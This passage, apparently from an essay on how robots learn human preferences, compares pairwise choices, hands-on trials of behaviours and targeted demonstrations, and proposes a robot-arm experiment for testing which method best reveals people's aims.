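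The robot could instead have people choose between two behaviours, and Merker and colleagues suggest adding such comparisons in future work. But each choice reveals at most one bit of information, as Hwang and colleagues point out. Singling out one of their 242 preferences would take at least eight perfectly reliable answers, because seven can distinguish only 128. If the person answered correctly 73% of the time, each choice would provide about 0.16 bits, and the robot would need roughly 50. Without a list of candidates, learning a single reward has often taken thousands of choices.

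Comparisons, like judgements of surgical attempts, miss any aim that affects what someone does but not what she chooses. A walker who watches two videos of herself, one at 103 steps a minute and one at 108, probably can't tell which rate uses less energy. But Selinger and colleagues' walkers adopted the rate that used less energy after trying a range of step rates. It would therefore be better to let people try both behaviours before choosing, at least when they can feel the difference but not see it.

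If the person can still perform the task, the most promising approach is probably to ask what to do in a situation where the candidates disagree, as de Haan and colleagues asked their expert. In the coffee example, the robot could arrange the table so that the path furthest from the laptop passes close to the person's face. If the demonstrator takes a path closer to the laptop, she has shown that something besides the laptop matters to her, whether or not she knows it.

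Researchers could compare these ways of asking by creating an aim they can verify. People would guide a robot arm that resists slightly more along some paths than others, with time to settle on an easier path. One group would then explain what they were trying to do, a second would choose between videos, a third would try two paths and choose between them, and a fourth would guide the arm again with the resistance changed. The researchers could then see which group's responses best predicted the paths people took after a further change in resistance. Straight afterwards, they could question everyone to find out who had noticed the differences in resistance.
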